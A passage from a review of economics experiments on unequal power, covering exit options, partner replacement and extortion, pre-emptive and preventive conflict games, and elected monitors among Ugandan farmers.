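Repeated play could restrain a strong player, because first movers who lose their contributions in one round can contribute less in the next. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, compared equal and unequal groups over repeated rounds of both games. In the unequal groups, the strong player could take what others had contributed or left, and had information the others lacked.

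Unequal power still lowered efficiency when the games were repeated, and again lowered it more in the common-pool game. But repetition may have changed who gained. In the one-round public-goods game, the averages imply that kings earned about $5.50 more than each first mover. In the repeated version, first movers did not earn less than the strong player, although they did in the repeated common-pool game.

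A strong player who wants others to keep contributing has to leave them a reason to. Cox and colleagues found that players put more into the pot when others did, so a king who took a lot could expect less to take later. That might explain why the strong player had no advantage in the public-goods game, but the same reasoning should apply in the common-pool game, where first movers could also protect themselves by leaving less. Since the possible payoffs were equivalent, the difference again seems to depend on whether players saw the pot as something others had given or as something already there to take.

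## What changes when one partner can leave more cheaply than the other?

Responders in the power-to-take games could destroy their own money but could not leave. When people can end a relationship, how much pressure each can put on the other depends partly on what each would lose by ending it. In one experiment, one rule for who came out ahead after a breakup nearly eliminated cooperation, while another raised it to about 90%. When one side has a lasting advantage, cooperation usually continues, but that side takes a larger share of the gains.

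### When leaving is equally easy for both

*Unlocking the doors of the prisoner's dilemma* (Boone and Macy, 1999) starts from the standard prediction that people cooperate more in lasting relationships than with occasional partners. On that view, the option to leave should reduce cooperation because it makes people less dependent on each other. But it also lets them be more selective, so cooperators can leave cheats and stay with one another.

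The simulations in *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) show both effects. If everyone cooperates with new partners from the start, a newcomer can cheat each partner once and move on. Cooperation is stable only if new partners begin by defecting on each other for a round or more, which makes serial cheating unprofitable. Even so, average cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave than when they could not, across the payoffs and continuation probabilities the team tested.

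Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, tested whether people cooperate more because they can choose whether to join or because they can threaten to leave. Pairs played a public-goods game once. Each person had 20 tokens, and each token earned 3 points for its owner if kept, or 2 points for each player if contributed. In one version, people chose beforehand between playing and taking 61 points, and contributions did not rise. In another, contributions rose when people could see what their partner had contributed and then cancel the game, which gave both players 61 points. The threat to cancel was credible because someone who contributed everything while their partner contributed nothing would earn 40 points against the partner's 100, so canceling would raise their own earnings by 21 points and lower the partner's by 39.

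Having the option to leave can also break up partnerships that work. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, put 316 people in Jena into pairs. In each period, each partner chose whether to work on a joint project or alone, and then how much effort to make. Effort made success more likely but didn't guarantee it, and neither partner learned how much effort the other had made.

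People earned an average of 7.9 units a period both when they could not leave and when they could leave but would earn nothing alone. Average earnings were lower when people could earn something alone, at 7.4, 7.1 and 7.2 units as the reward for working alone rose. The joint projects that survived earned about 8 units in every version, so easier exit did not result in better surviving partnerships. Many people left because they feared their partner was about to. Those who left underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by about 20 to 29 percentage points. The published version of the study, *Better stuck together or free to go?*, also concludes that higher barriers to exit made people better off.

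The two experiments may have produced different results because participants had different information when they decided. In Nosenzo and Tufano's game, they knew what their partner had contributed and could choose to leave only if the partner had cheated. Participants in Jena had to guess, and often guessed too pessimistically.

### Equal exits in a noisy game

In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) studied equal and unequal exit options in the same game, with 291 people at the University of Pittsburgh. In every round, two partners each chose whether to put effort into a joint project, at a cost of $1. The project succeeded 98% of the time if both made the effort, 50% if only one did, and 10% if neither did. The partners split $5 after a success and $2 after a failure. Each saw whether the project had succeeded, but not whether the other had made the effort.

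Making the effort counts as cooperating, and on average the choices paid as follows.

| Your average earnings | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1.47 | $0.75 |
| You defect | $1.75 | $1.15 |

After each round, the game had a 4/5 chance of continuing, so its expected length was five rounds. In most versions, either partner could end the relationship in any round. Each then received a fixed sum for that round and every later one until the game ended. People played many games with changing partners.

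When both partners received the same sum, the option to leave seemed to increase cooperation. In the first round, 62.6% of people cooperated if they could leave, compared with 48.5% if they could not. Gaudeul and colleagues rightly warn that average cooperation can look higher with an exit option just because relationships tend to end before their less cooperative later rounds, but this can't explain a difference in the first round.

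The payoff from leaving had little effect on cooperation. In ongoing relationships, people cooperated 58% of the time when leaving paid $0.75 a round and 59% when it paid $1.25. The payoff had more effect on how people punished. After cooperating in a round that failed, they ended the relationship 4% of the time when leaving paid less than $1 and 27% when it paid more. When leaving paid little, those who wanted to punish mostly stayed and defected.

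In theory, nobody should leave for less than $1.15, the average payoff when both partners defect. But people started leaving in large numbers when leaving paid $1.05. They were probably being cautious, since a defector is sure of only $1 and needs a success to get more. With so many leaving, pairs achieved about 24% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with an average of 47% when leaving paid less than $1. Only 16 people played the $1.05 version, so its exact figure is uncertain.

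### Who gets more after a breakup

Wilson and Wu then made the exit payments unequal and varied the rule for who got the larger one. The computer broke ties at random. The table shows behavior in the last ten games of each session, when players had experience, and includes a version with equal exit payments for comparison.

| | Both partners got $1.25 | Leaver got $1.25, other got $0.75 | Leaver got $1.25, other got $1.35 | More cooperative partner got $1.25, other got $0.75 |
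|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in round 1 | 57.1% | 8.9% | 47.9% | 89.3% |
| Cooperated in round 5 | 31.4% | 0.7% | 28.6% | 74.4% |
| Relationships still going, rounds 2–5 | 69.8% | 1.1% | 75.5% | 93.7% |

Rewarding the partner who left led people to leave quickly, with 89% ending the relationship in the first round. When both partners left, each got $1 on average, less than the $1.15 they would have earned by staying and defecting on each other.

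People left because staying was risky. Someone whose partner left first got only $0.75 for the rest of the game. Suppose a player believes that the partner will either leave at once or cooperate for good. If the partner leaves, leaving too pays $1 on average instead of $0.75. If the partner would have cooperated, leaving pays $1.25 instead of $1.47. Leaving is therefore better if the chance that the partner will leave is above about 47%. A player who also fears being cheated should leave at an even lower chance. Mutual defection could not serve as a fallback, since either partner would rather leave and take $1.25.

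Wilson and Wu compare this to law and accounting firms in trouble. Partners who leave early can take clients with them, while those who stay may be left with the debts.

**Compensating the partner left behind** changed how people punished more than how often they cooperated. First-round cooperation was somewhat lower than in the equal version, but the difference from similar equal versions could be due to chance. After cooperating in a round that failed, only 9% of people ended the relationship and 49% defected, compared with 27% and 25% when the exits were equal and paid more than $1.

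Each partner wanted the other to be the one to leave. While both stayed and defected, each earned 10 cents a round less than they would have earned by leaving. But if one left, the other would earn 10 cents a round more than the one who left. An employee who gets severance pay only if the firm ends the contract has a similar reason to work badly instead of resigning.

**Rewarding the more cooperative partner** produced the most cooperation of any version. The computer gave the larger payment to whoever had cooperated more often. Leaving therefore punished a cheat harshly, cutting their earnings to $0.75, compared with $1.15 from mutual defection. It also benefited the cooperator, who earned $0.75 a round with a constant defector and could get $1.25 by leaving.

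People seldom needed to use the option to leave. After cooperating in a round where cooperation failed, about two-thirds cooperated again. One reason may be that they lost little by being patient, because someone who kept cooperating also kept their claim to the larger payment. First-round cooperation rose with experience, from 82% in the first ten games to 89% in the last ten, whereas it fell over time when the exits were equal. Pairs achieved 77% of the possible gain from cooperation, more than in any other version.

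The payments were $1.25 and $0.75 both when the leaver got more and when the more cooperative partner did, so the size of the inequality can't explain why first-round cooperation was 9% in one case and 89% in the other. The comparison with the third rule is less clean, because the partner left behind got only 10 cents more than the leaver, and a larger gap might have harmed cooperation more. Each unequal version also had only two sessions, with 27 to 29 people in total. The computer had a complete record of the partners' choices, which no real judge or arbitrator has.

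In all these versions, both partners began with the same chance of getting the larger payment, and their behavior decided who got it. Wilson and Wu did not test a permanent advantage for one side. They expected such an advantage to work much like equal exits in theory, but warned that it could also support "abusive" outcomes, in which one partner defects and the other keeps cooperating for fear of being left.

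Their payoffs can show how this might work. Suppose one partner always gets $1.25 after a breakup, the other always gets $0.75, and each can see what the other does. The strong partner defects in three rounds out of four, chosen at random, and will leave if the weak one ever defects. A weak partner who always cooperates earns $0.93 a round, which is less than mutual defection pays but more than the $0.75 from being left. Defecting once would gain the weak partner about 37 cents, then lose about 72 cents over the expected rest of the game. The threat is credible because the strong partner would rather leave for $1.25 than stay for mutual defection. The strong partner earns $1.68 a round under this arrangement, more than under full cooperation.

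### A permanent right to replace the partner

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric power boosts extortion in an economic experiment*, gave one side a lasting advantage of this kind. The participants were 167 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. A "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. In each game, both players got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing.

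In 17 groups, the players stayed together throughout. In the other 29, a third single player waited outside the game, earning nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap either active single player for the one waiting. Single players could neither leave nor choose a different double player.

| Average earnings per interaction | No replacement | Replacement possible |
|---|---|---|
| Double player | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
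| Single players | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |

The right to replace people raised cooperation, but the double players got nearly all of the benefit. They mostly replaced single players who cooperated little. A single player who had cooperated at most half of the time had a 51% chance of being replaced, compared with 17% for one who had cooperated more. Single players were also in effect competing with each other, because whichever of the two active single players cooperated less had a 61% chance of being replaced.

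Earnings per interaction understate what single players lost by being replaceable, because they exclude the rounds a player sat out. Three single players shared two places, so each played 40 of the 60 rounds on average. At the average earnings in the table, that comes to about €7.80 per player for the whole game, compared with about €11.30 in groups without replacement. The design made some loss of this kind unavoidable, but the double player decided who sat out.

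### How extortion works

An extortionate strategy rewards the partner for cooperating but returns less than it receives. Constant defection, by contrast, gives the partner no reason to cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a precise form of extortion in 2012.

In one such strategy with these payoffs, the extortioner always defects after the partner has defected. The extortioner cooperates with probability 9/13 (69%) after both have cooperated, and with probability 7/13 (54%) after defecting on a cooperating partner.

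A partner who always defects gets 10 cents a round, and so does the extortioner. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 out of 11 rounds. The average earnings are then

partner: 7/11 × 30 = 19.1 cents

extortioner: 7/11 × 30 + 4/11 × 50 = 37.3 cents.

The partner has gained 9.1 cents over mutual defection and the extortioner 27.3 cents. The probabilities maintain this three-to-one ratio in the long run, whatever the partner does. A partner who cares only about money should therefore cooperate fully, even though most of the gain goes to the extortioner.

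People playing as equals often refuse to cooperate with an extortioner. According to Hilbe and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people were willing to defect for a while at their own expense to deny an extortioner the extra profit. In this example, a partner who stops cooperating gives up 9.1 cents a round and costs the extortioner 27.3 cents, so refusal is a fairly cheap punishment.

Refusing to cooperate costs single players much more when they can be replaced. A single player who could not be replaced could guarantee at least 10 cents a round by defecting. One who could be replaced might get nothing, so their minmax payoff fell from 10 cents to zero. In theory, the double player can then defect in almost every round while both active single players always cooperate. Fair outcomes are also possible in theory, with or without replacement.

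### How many people used the advantage

Hilbe and colleagues called double players extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their single players and the single player who cooperated least also earned least. By this definition, 13 of the 29 double players who could replace people were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not.

| Groups in which replacement was possible | With an extortioner | Without one |
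|---|---|---|
| Double player cooperated | 37% | 52% |
| Single players cooperated | 59% | 52% |
| Double player earned | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Single players earned | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The two players together earned 43.2 cents per interaction when one was an extortioner and 44.2 cents when neither was, so extortioners gained almost entirely at their partners' expense. More than half of their earnings came from rounds in which they defected and the partner cooperated. They returned a partner's cooperation 43% of the time, compared with 78% for single players.

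Players who resisted extortion earned less. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative single player earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with €7.53 in the other groups. In questionnaires afterwards, many players who had lost their place seemed to regret how they had played early on.

Part of the extortioners' advantage comes from how they were defined. Double players counted as extortioners only if they got more cooperation than they gave, so the category leaves out those who tried to exploit people and failed. Comparing groups with and without replacement avoids this problem. Double players earned 3.6 cents more per interaction when they could replace people.

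More than half of the double players did not use their position to extort, although nearly all said they knew they had the upper hand. The punishers in Bonn abused their power far more often, but a single unfair fine counted as abuse there, whereas double players counted as extortioners only if they took more than they gave over the whole game.

### Holding on to someone who wants to leave

A strong partner may also be able to stop the other from leaving. Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, studied what happens when one person can force another to play. Students in Barcelona played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with six partners at a time. Each partner got 5 points if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 6 and the defector got 7. Not playing was worth 0, which was better than mutual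 defection.

In one version of Hauk and Nagel's experiment, everyone had to play. In another, each round went ahead only if both partners agreed. In the version they call unilateral choice, it went ahead if either partner wanted to play. Each partner could therefore make the other play, but because both had this power, neither had a permanent advantage.

| Share of all choices | Everyone had to play | Either partner could insist | Both had to agree |
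|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| Defected | 64% | 26% | 20% |
| Did not play | – | 36% | 54% |
| Cooperated, counting only games played | 36% | 58% | 51% |

Hauk and Nagel consider unilateral choice the best of the three rules. It produced much less defection than compulsory play and more cooperation in total than mutual agreement. They explain that a cooperator whose partner wants to leave still has a chance to win them over, whereas when both have to agree, one partner's refusal prevents them from playing.

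The cooperation came mainly from people who had chosen to play. People who had chosen not to play defected 81% of the time when their partner insisted, compared with 24% for those who had chosen to play. Compulsion may not have caused these defections, because many people had probably decided to stay out when things were already going badly. People chose to stay out 2% of the time after mutual cooperation and 68% of the time after mutual defection.

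The comparison suggests that being able to replace a partner is more useful than being able to keep one. A double player could threaten to leave a single player with no earnings, whereas someone who insisted on playing in Barcelona got a partner who could still defect and usually did.

### Members a group cannot do without

People can also gain power because others would lose a lot without them. Van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Centrality and Cooperation in Networks*, using a public-goods game with 250 students in Amsterdam. Groups of five played five rounds together. In each round, every player had 50 points, and each point a player put in the pot gave every member 0.6 points.

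In some groups, members could vote after each round to expel someone, who then got 50 points a round and no longer took part. Expelling one person usually left the other four together. But in some of these groups, expelling the central player split the other four into two separate pairs.

If one member gives nothing and the other four give everything, each of the four earns 120 points. They can expel an ordinary member who free-rides and still earn 120 each. Expelling a central player who free-rides splits the four into two separate pairs, and each person earns only 60. The others therefore have good reason to tolerate a central player who gives nothing.

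Members were more tolerant of central players. In the fitted model, the chance of being expelled for contributing nothing was 70% for an ordinary member but only 26% for a central player.

Central players took only modest advantage of this. They gave 34.7 points on average, while the others in their groups gave 38.6, and they earned 3.7% more. Few gave nothing, and many gave between 40 and 44 points in rounds when most of the others gave 45 or more. Van Leeuwen and colleagues could not tell whether central players had correctly judged how much the others would accept or whether the others would have let them take more.

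Groups with a central player earned no less than other groups that could expel people. Central players gave less than the other members of their groups, but it is less clear that their position made them less generous. In groups without a central player, the person in the middle position on the screen gave 34.6 points, almost exactly as much as central players did. The gap appeared because the other members gave more when there was a central player (38.6 points against 35.0), though that increase could be due to chance.

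*Authority and Centrality* by van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015), an earlier version of the work, also gave some players the power to divide the pot. When members could vote people out, they often expelled these players very early, even though these players had initially cooperated as much as anyone else. Expelling such a player cost the others little if that player did not also connect the group, because the remaining four then shared the pot equally. Members seem to have tolerated a powerful player when expulsion would have been expensive, rather than when the player behaved well.

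### When workers are scarce

In labor markets, whichever side is scarcer can leave a partner more easily, so firms have the advantage when there are more workers than jobs.

*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2008) compared the two cases in experimental markets where firms could not enforce high effort and had to rely on workers to keep informal agreements. Unemployment gives workers one reason to do so, because a worker who shirks may lose a valuable job. In theory, a good outside option should weaken this reason.

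Lasting relationships were less common when workers were scarce, but workers still made enough effort that the market as a whole performed no worse. Firms paid good performers more than the going wage, which gave them something to lose by moving. Brown and colleagues conclude that unemployment is not necessary to motivate workers.

The same solution would restore cooperation between the stuck and mobile partners in the earlier example, with δ = 0.75 and an outside option of 0.5 a round. If the stuck partner handed over one-eighth of their earnings after each round of cooperation, the mobile partner would have just enough reason to stay. The stuck partner would keep 0.875 a round instead of getting nothing. For this to work, the partners must be able to divide their payoffs, which most of the prisoner's dilemmas in these experiments do not allow, and the mobile partner must trust that the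 payment will come.

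## What happens when power shifts, or when either side could strike first?

In most of the experiments so far, players kept the power they started with, and only some compared one-sided power with power on both sides. When both players can do serious harm, they may do worse than if only one could, because each may attack out of fear of the other. When power is about to shift, the side losing it may fight while it still has the advantage.

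### Two trucks and one road

*The effect of threat upon interpersonal bargaining*, published by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss in 1960, reports an early experiment on this question. Two players ran rival trucking firms, Acme and Bolt, and each made 20 trips. A trip paid 60 cents, minus one cent for every second it took. The firms' shortest routes shared a one-lane stretch of road, which they entered from opposite ends, so one truck had to give way. Each firm also had a private route, but it was so long that it lost money. The players could not talk, but both could profit by taking turns to go first.

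In some pairs, Acme also controlled a gate that could shut Bolt out of the shared road. In others, both players had gates.

| Average earnings over 20 trips | No gates | Only Acme had a gate | Both had gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | $1.22 | −$1.19 | −$4.07 |
| Bolt | $0.81 | −$2.87 | −$4.69 |
| Together | $2.03 | −$4.06 | −$8.75 |

When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but ended up $2.41 worse off than when neither player had one. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) points out that even Bolt was better off in this case than when both players had gates. *The Face of Bargaining*, an early summary of the findings, reports that players maximized their payoffs only when neither could threaten the other.

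When Deutsch and Krauss later let players talk during the game, most said little and did no better.

Critics objected that the players won and lost only imaginary money. A player with nothing real to lose may treat the game as a contest and enjoy blocking the other truck. When Philip Gallo repeated the game with two gates in 1966, pairs playing for real money cooperated much more than those playing for imaginary money. The losses in the table are therefore a poor guide to what people would do with their own money at risk.

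The gates are also a problem because closing one not only threatened the other player but immediately stopped their truck and cost them money. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about the effects of obstruction than about the effects of threats alone. Later experimenters separated the warning from the harm, and some found that threats helped players coordinate.

### Striking out of fear

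The truckers' interests conflicted because only one could go first. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) removed that conflict. Two strangers each had 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 yen, and disabled the other's button. Nobody received the 1,000 yen.

About half of the participants attacked when both players had a working button. When only one did, just 1 in 26 attacked.

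This comparison separates two motives that are mixed in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player may defect out of greed, hoping to profit from a partner who cooperates, or out of fear that the partner will defect. In the button game, greed is a reason not to attack, because the most anyone can end with is the 1,500 yen they already have. The remaining motives for attacking are fear and spite, the wish to end up ahead of the other person even at a cost. A player facing someone without a button has nothing to fear but could still attack out of spite, and almost nobody in that position attacked.

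Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, argues that players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. Wanting to attack was indeed unreasonable, but expecting an attack was not. Suppose the other player attacks with probability q, and each is equally likely to be faster if both try. The expected earnings are then

attacking: (1 − q) × 1,400 + q × (1,400 + 500)/2 = 1,400 − 450q

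waiting: (1 − q) × 1,500 + q × 500 = 1,500 − 1,000q.

Attacking earns more than waiting if the chance that the other player will attack is above 18%. About half of the players attacked, so a player who expected this would have earned 175 yen more on average by attacking. If everyone had expected peace, waiting would have been best for everyone, so the fear of being attacked was self-fulfilling.

The attack rate varied across experiments. It was about 30% in a second study by Simunovic and colleagues that used the same game. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a version in which 176 students each had 1,000 yen and an attack took away only 500. The smaller loss raised the break-even probability to 33%. Only 19% attacked, so waiting was the better choice on average. The lower damage may explain the lower attack rate, but the experiments also differed in other ways,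 and nobody varied the damage within a single experiment.

The players' own accounts support the fear explanation. In the 2017 experiment, attackers rated their worry that the other would press first at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for those who held back. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would have been happier if neither had attacked than if they had attacked successfully, and 5 said the reverse. The players answered after the game, so some attackers may have been making excuses. But the game with only one working button supports the same conclusion without relying on self-reports.

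Disarming one side removes the other side's reason to attack out of fear, but the armed side may still attack if it can gain by doing so. Attacking earns nothing in this game, whereas takers in the power-to-take games could profit from their power and usually claimed more than half of the other player's money.

### One against three

In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and groups of three play a similar game. Each person had 500 yen. An attack cost each attacker 100 yen and each victim 400. Groups had five minutes to discuss what to do and then made a joint decision.

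Groups facing a lone individual attacked most. The team had expected people to attack more when they faced a group, because people tend to find groups more threatening than individuals. The published test statistics imply the following attack rates, with 50 cases in each condition.

| | Facing an individual | Facing a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals attacked | 42% | 34% |
| Groups of three attacked | 72% | 44% |

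Mifune and colleagues suggest that groups had more to lose in total. A lone player could destroy 1,200 yen of the group's money, while the group could destroy only 400 yen of the lone player's. But each person stood to lose the same 400 yen whichever side attacked. They also suggest that groups expected a frightened individual to strike first. If groups did expect this, they were wrong, because individuals facing a group attacked no more often than anyone else. With these payoffs, attacking earns more than waiting only if the other side's chance of attacking is above 40%. Lone players facing a group attacked 34% of the time, so the groups would have earned slightly more on average by waiting.

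### When the threat lasts

The button games last a minute at most, so players have no time to build trust. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had two players earn money over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other in any round. The deactivated player lost all earnings so far, earned much less from then on, and could never strike back.

Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. They found no sign of pure spite but a strong fear of it, and hostility fell considerably when players trusted each other. Both this game and the button game suggest that people overestimate how many others would hurt them for no reason, but in this game players also had time to show that they were peaceful.

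### A promise that nobody can believe

A pre-emptive strike is a response to an attack that may come at any moment. A preventive war is an attempt to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and it can make sense even if the rival has no wish to attack. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied preventive war with a game in which only the declining player could start a fight, so that player had no reason to fear an attack.

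The game has two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight in either stage cancels all offers and ends the game. The winner gets all 20 tokens, and each side pays 5 for fighting. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

The declining player earns an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens by fighting in the first stage, but only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 by fighting in the second. A declining player who has already accepted at least 1 token therefore gains nothing by fighting in the second stage, so a selfish rising player will offer nothing then. The most the declining player can count on from peace is all of the first 10 tokens, which is less than 11, so in theory the declining player should fight at once.

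An early fight leaves the rising player with 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1 tokens on average. Both players would do better than this if the rising player gave up 10 tokens now and 2 later, which would leave the declining player with 12 and the rising player with 8. But the rising player will have no reason to hand over the 2 tokens later, and the declining player knows it. This is the commitment problem, in which a player who will be stronger later cannot make a believable promise to share then. Both players know all the odds and payoffs, so the fight is not caused by a misunderstanding.

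The team ran this game and six variations with 470 students in Nanjing. Each student played 20 rounds, usually with a new partner and a randomly assigned role each time. The earnings in the table exclude the fixed 5 tokens everyone received each round.

| | Should the declining player fight in stage 1? | Fought in stage 1 | Rising player earned | Declining player earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Yes | 57% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
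| Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | No | 41% | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Rising player's promises are binding | No | 44% | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Players chat before each round | Yes | 29% | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Same partner and role throughout | Yes | 37% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Fighting costs each player 9 | No | 27% | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Fighting costs each player 1 | Yes | 72% | 4.8 | 13.7 |

Rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. In the basic game, they offered 8.3 tokens on average in the first stage and about half a token in the second. They could announce a plan for the second stage beforehand, but declining players ignored it.

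Declining players followed the theory less closely. When offered all 10 tokens in the first stage of the basic game, they fought only 47% of the time, although accepting was worth a token less than fighting. Some probably preferred a safe 10 to a gamble that paid either 15 or −5. Others may have accepted because 10 tokens is half of the total. Concern for fairness also caused fights that the theory rules out. When fighting cost 9, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players often fought unless they got 10. Rising players learned to offer 10, and fights almost disappeared in later rounds.

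Binding promises made fights less common, which supports the idea that the inability to commit is part of the problem. But the whole benefit went to the declining players. In 42% of cases, the rising players promised less than the 11 tokens needed to match the value of fighting, and others promised more than they had to.

Non-binding chat worked better than binding promises. Pairs seem to have used it to agree on equal splits, either 10 tokens now and none later, or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 31% of the time after chatting, compared with 66% in the basic game. Abbink and colleagues doubt that chat worked by making promises more believable, because the plans that rising players formally announced still had no clear effect. But a player who expected nothing more would have had little reason to accept 5 tokens, so some players probably did believe what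 their partners told them in the chat.

### When a longer future makes things worse

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a higher probability of another round makes cooperation easier, because a player who cheats has more to lose. But when power is shifting, it can make cooperation harder, because a declining player expects to spend more rounds being weak.

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this using a model by the political scientist James Fearon. In each round, two players divide a sum of 1. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a fight gets the whole sum in that round and every later one. The rising player wins with probability p₁ in the first round and p₂ from then on, and fighting costs the declining player c. No first offer is good enough to prevent a fight if

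δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Tingley used p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2. At δ = 0.7, the left side of the condition is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so the declining player should fight. Fighting at once is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.2 = 2.13. Accepting the whole sum in the first round is worth only 1 + 0.7 × 0.24/0.3 = 1.56, because the declining player can expect just 0.24 in each later round. At δ = 0.3, the left side is negative, and a first-round offer of about 0.73 should prevent a fight.

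Seventy-two students played the game, half at each value of δ. Each student played everyone else in their session once, and then went through all the pairings again.

| First-round offers that ended in a fight | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

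At first, the length of the future made no overall difference to how often players fought. With experience, they fought more when the future was longer (δ = 0.7 rather than 0.3), although the gap across all offers could still be due to chance. The gap is much clearer among generous offers, where the theory predicts the largest difference. An offer above 0.73 should prevent a fight at δ = 0.3 but not at δ = 0.7. Many of the other fights at δ = 0.3 happened because the rising player offered too little, an average of only 0.63 even the second time through.

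Tingley thinks players had to learn the logic of the game, and ran it with students before and after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to fight, but the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. The change between the first and second time through the game is better evidence of learning.

A longer future differs from a lasting partnership. In Nanjing, fights were less common when the same two people played all 20 rounds, because the declining player started each round strong again and both players could build a reputation. In Tingley's game, power shifted once and never shifted back, so the declining player had no later chance to punish a broken promise.

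### When the junior becomes the senior

The declining players in these experiments knew they were about to lose power. In the Melbourne experiment, seniors could demand effort from juniors and fine them, and had no warning that they would lose this power. After ten rounds, the experimenters told each pair that they would swap roles and play ten more. This time, both players knew how effort affected both their earnings, so juniors who had not known this before learned how their seniors had treated them.

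Players who had given more effort as juniors tended to get more as seniors. In pairs whose junior had been uninformed, each extra unit of average effort in the first half went with 0.68 more units in the second. In the other pairs, the figure was only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance, but excluding one very unusual pair raises it to 0.53. Nikiforakis and colleagues conclude that exploited juniors were more likely to exploit the other player in turn.

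Revenge is a plausible explanation, but the experimenters did not randomly assign which juniors were exploited. A senior who had demanded an effort of 6 may also have been readier than others to accept such a demand later. The experimenters did randomly assign whether the junior was informed, and this made no clear difference to effort after the swap. Effort averaged 3.37 in pairs whose junior had been uninformed and 3.10 in the rest, both close to the fair level of 3. Most former juniors therefore did not, or could not, get much more than a fair share, even after seniors had taken advantage of their ignorance.

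The players' ratings suggest they thought others would accept repayment in kind, but not a demand that went beyond what the new senior had suffered. On the scale from 1 (very acceptable) to 4 (very unacceptable), they rated a new senior's demand for an effort of 5 at about 1.6 if the other player had previously used fines to get 5 from the new senior, and at about 2.7 if the other player had asked only for the fair level. They rated a demand for 7 at about 2.9 if the other player had forced the new senior to give 5.

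## Do the laboratory results hold in villages, households and labour markets?

Most participants in these experiments were students who met for an hour or two under an experimenter's rules. Field studies of unequal power are rarer, and their findings match the laboratory results only on some points. Ugandan farmers contributed more under a punisher they had elected than under one picked at random. Namibian villagers who could all fine each other contributed no more than before and ended up poorer. The evidence on leaving comes mainly from changes in the law. When American spouses and migrant workers in the Gulf no longer needed permission to leave, many seem to have benefited without leaving.

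### Farmers who elect their punisher

Between 2005 and 2009, an American-funded project helped about 60,000 small farmers in Uganda form more than 200 associations to sell their crops together. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, describes their dilemma. Middlemen come to the farm and pay cash on delivery, so each member is tempted to sell to them. But the middlemen's price depends on the price the association can get, which depends on how much it has to sell. If too many members sell to middlemen, joint selling collapses.

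The associations already rely on a few leaders to punish side-selling. More than 70% of the members surveyed said it was forbidden and punishable, and over a quarter of those said they had been warned or punished for it. Three-quarters of the leaders said they tried to find out who was doing it.

Grossman and the sociologist Delia Baldassarri had 1,543 members of 50 associations play a public-goods game in which the pot doubled. Nobody could punish in some groups, while in others one person, the monitor, could fine players after the first two rounds. The experimenters either drew the monitor at random or let the players elect one by secret ballot.

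Contributions rose under a randomly chosen monitor and rose further under an elected one. The experimenters decided which groups got which arrangement, so both differences are good evidence of cause and effect. The Bonn experiment did not allow the first comparison, because every group there had a sole punisher.

An elected monitor might do better for several reasons. Players may feel more obliged to obey someone they helped to choose, which is what Grossman means by legitimacy. They may also elect more capable people. Monitors might also work harder to win re-election, but that can't explain the result here, because players elected a monitor once for all the remaining rounds. In Maastricht, members could take back the power they had given away, which left open whether cooperation depended on their being able to do so. This experiment shows that an election can increase cooperation even when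 nobody can reverse it.

It is harder to rule out that voters chose better monitors. Grossman drew the players from six different villages and left out anyone who held office in an association, so that voters would know little about the candidates. Even so, the elected monitors were disproportionately male, locally born, educated and rich, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?*, a short commentary on the experiment. Grossman's analysis adjusts for monitors' characteristics, but it cannot adjust for qualities that voters noticed and the researchers did not record. Legitimacy plausibly explains the extra cooperation, though some of that cooperation may have come from the kind of person who won.

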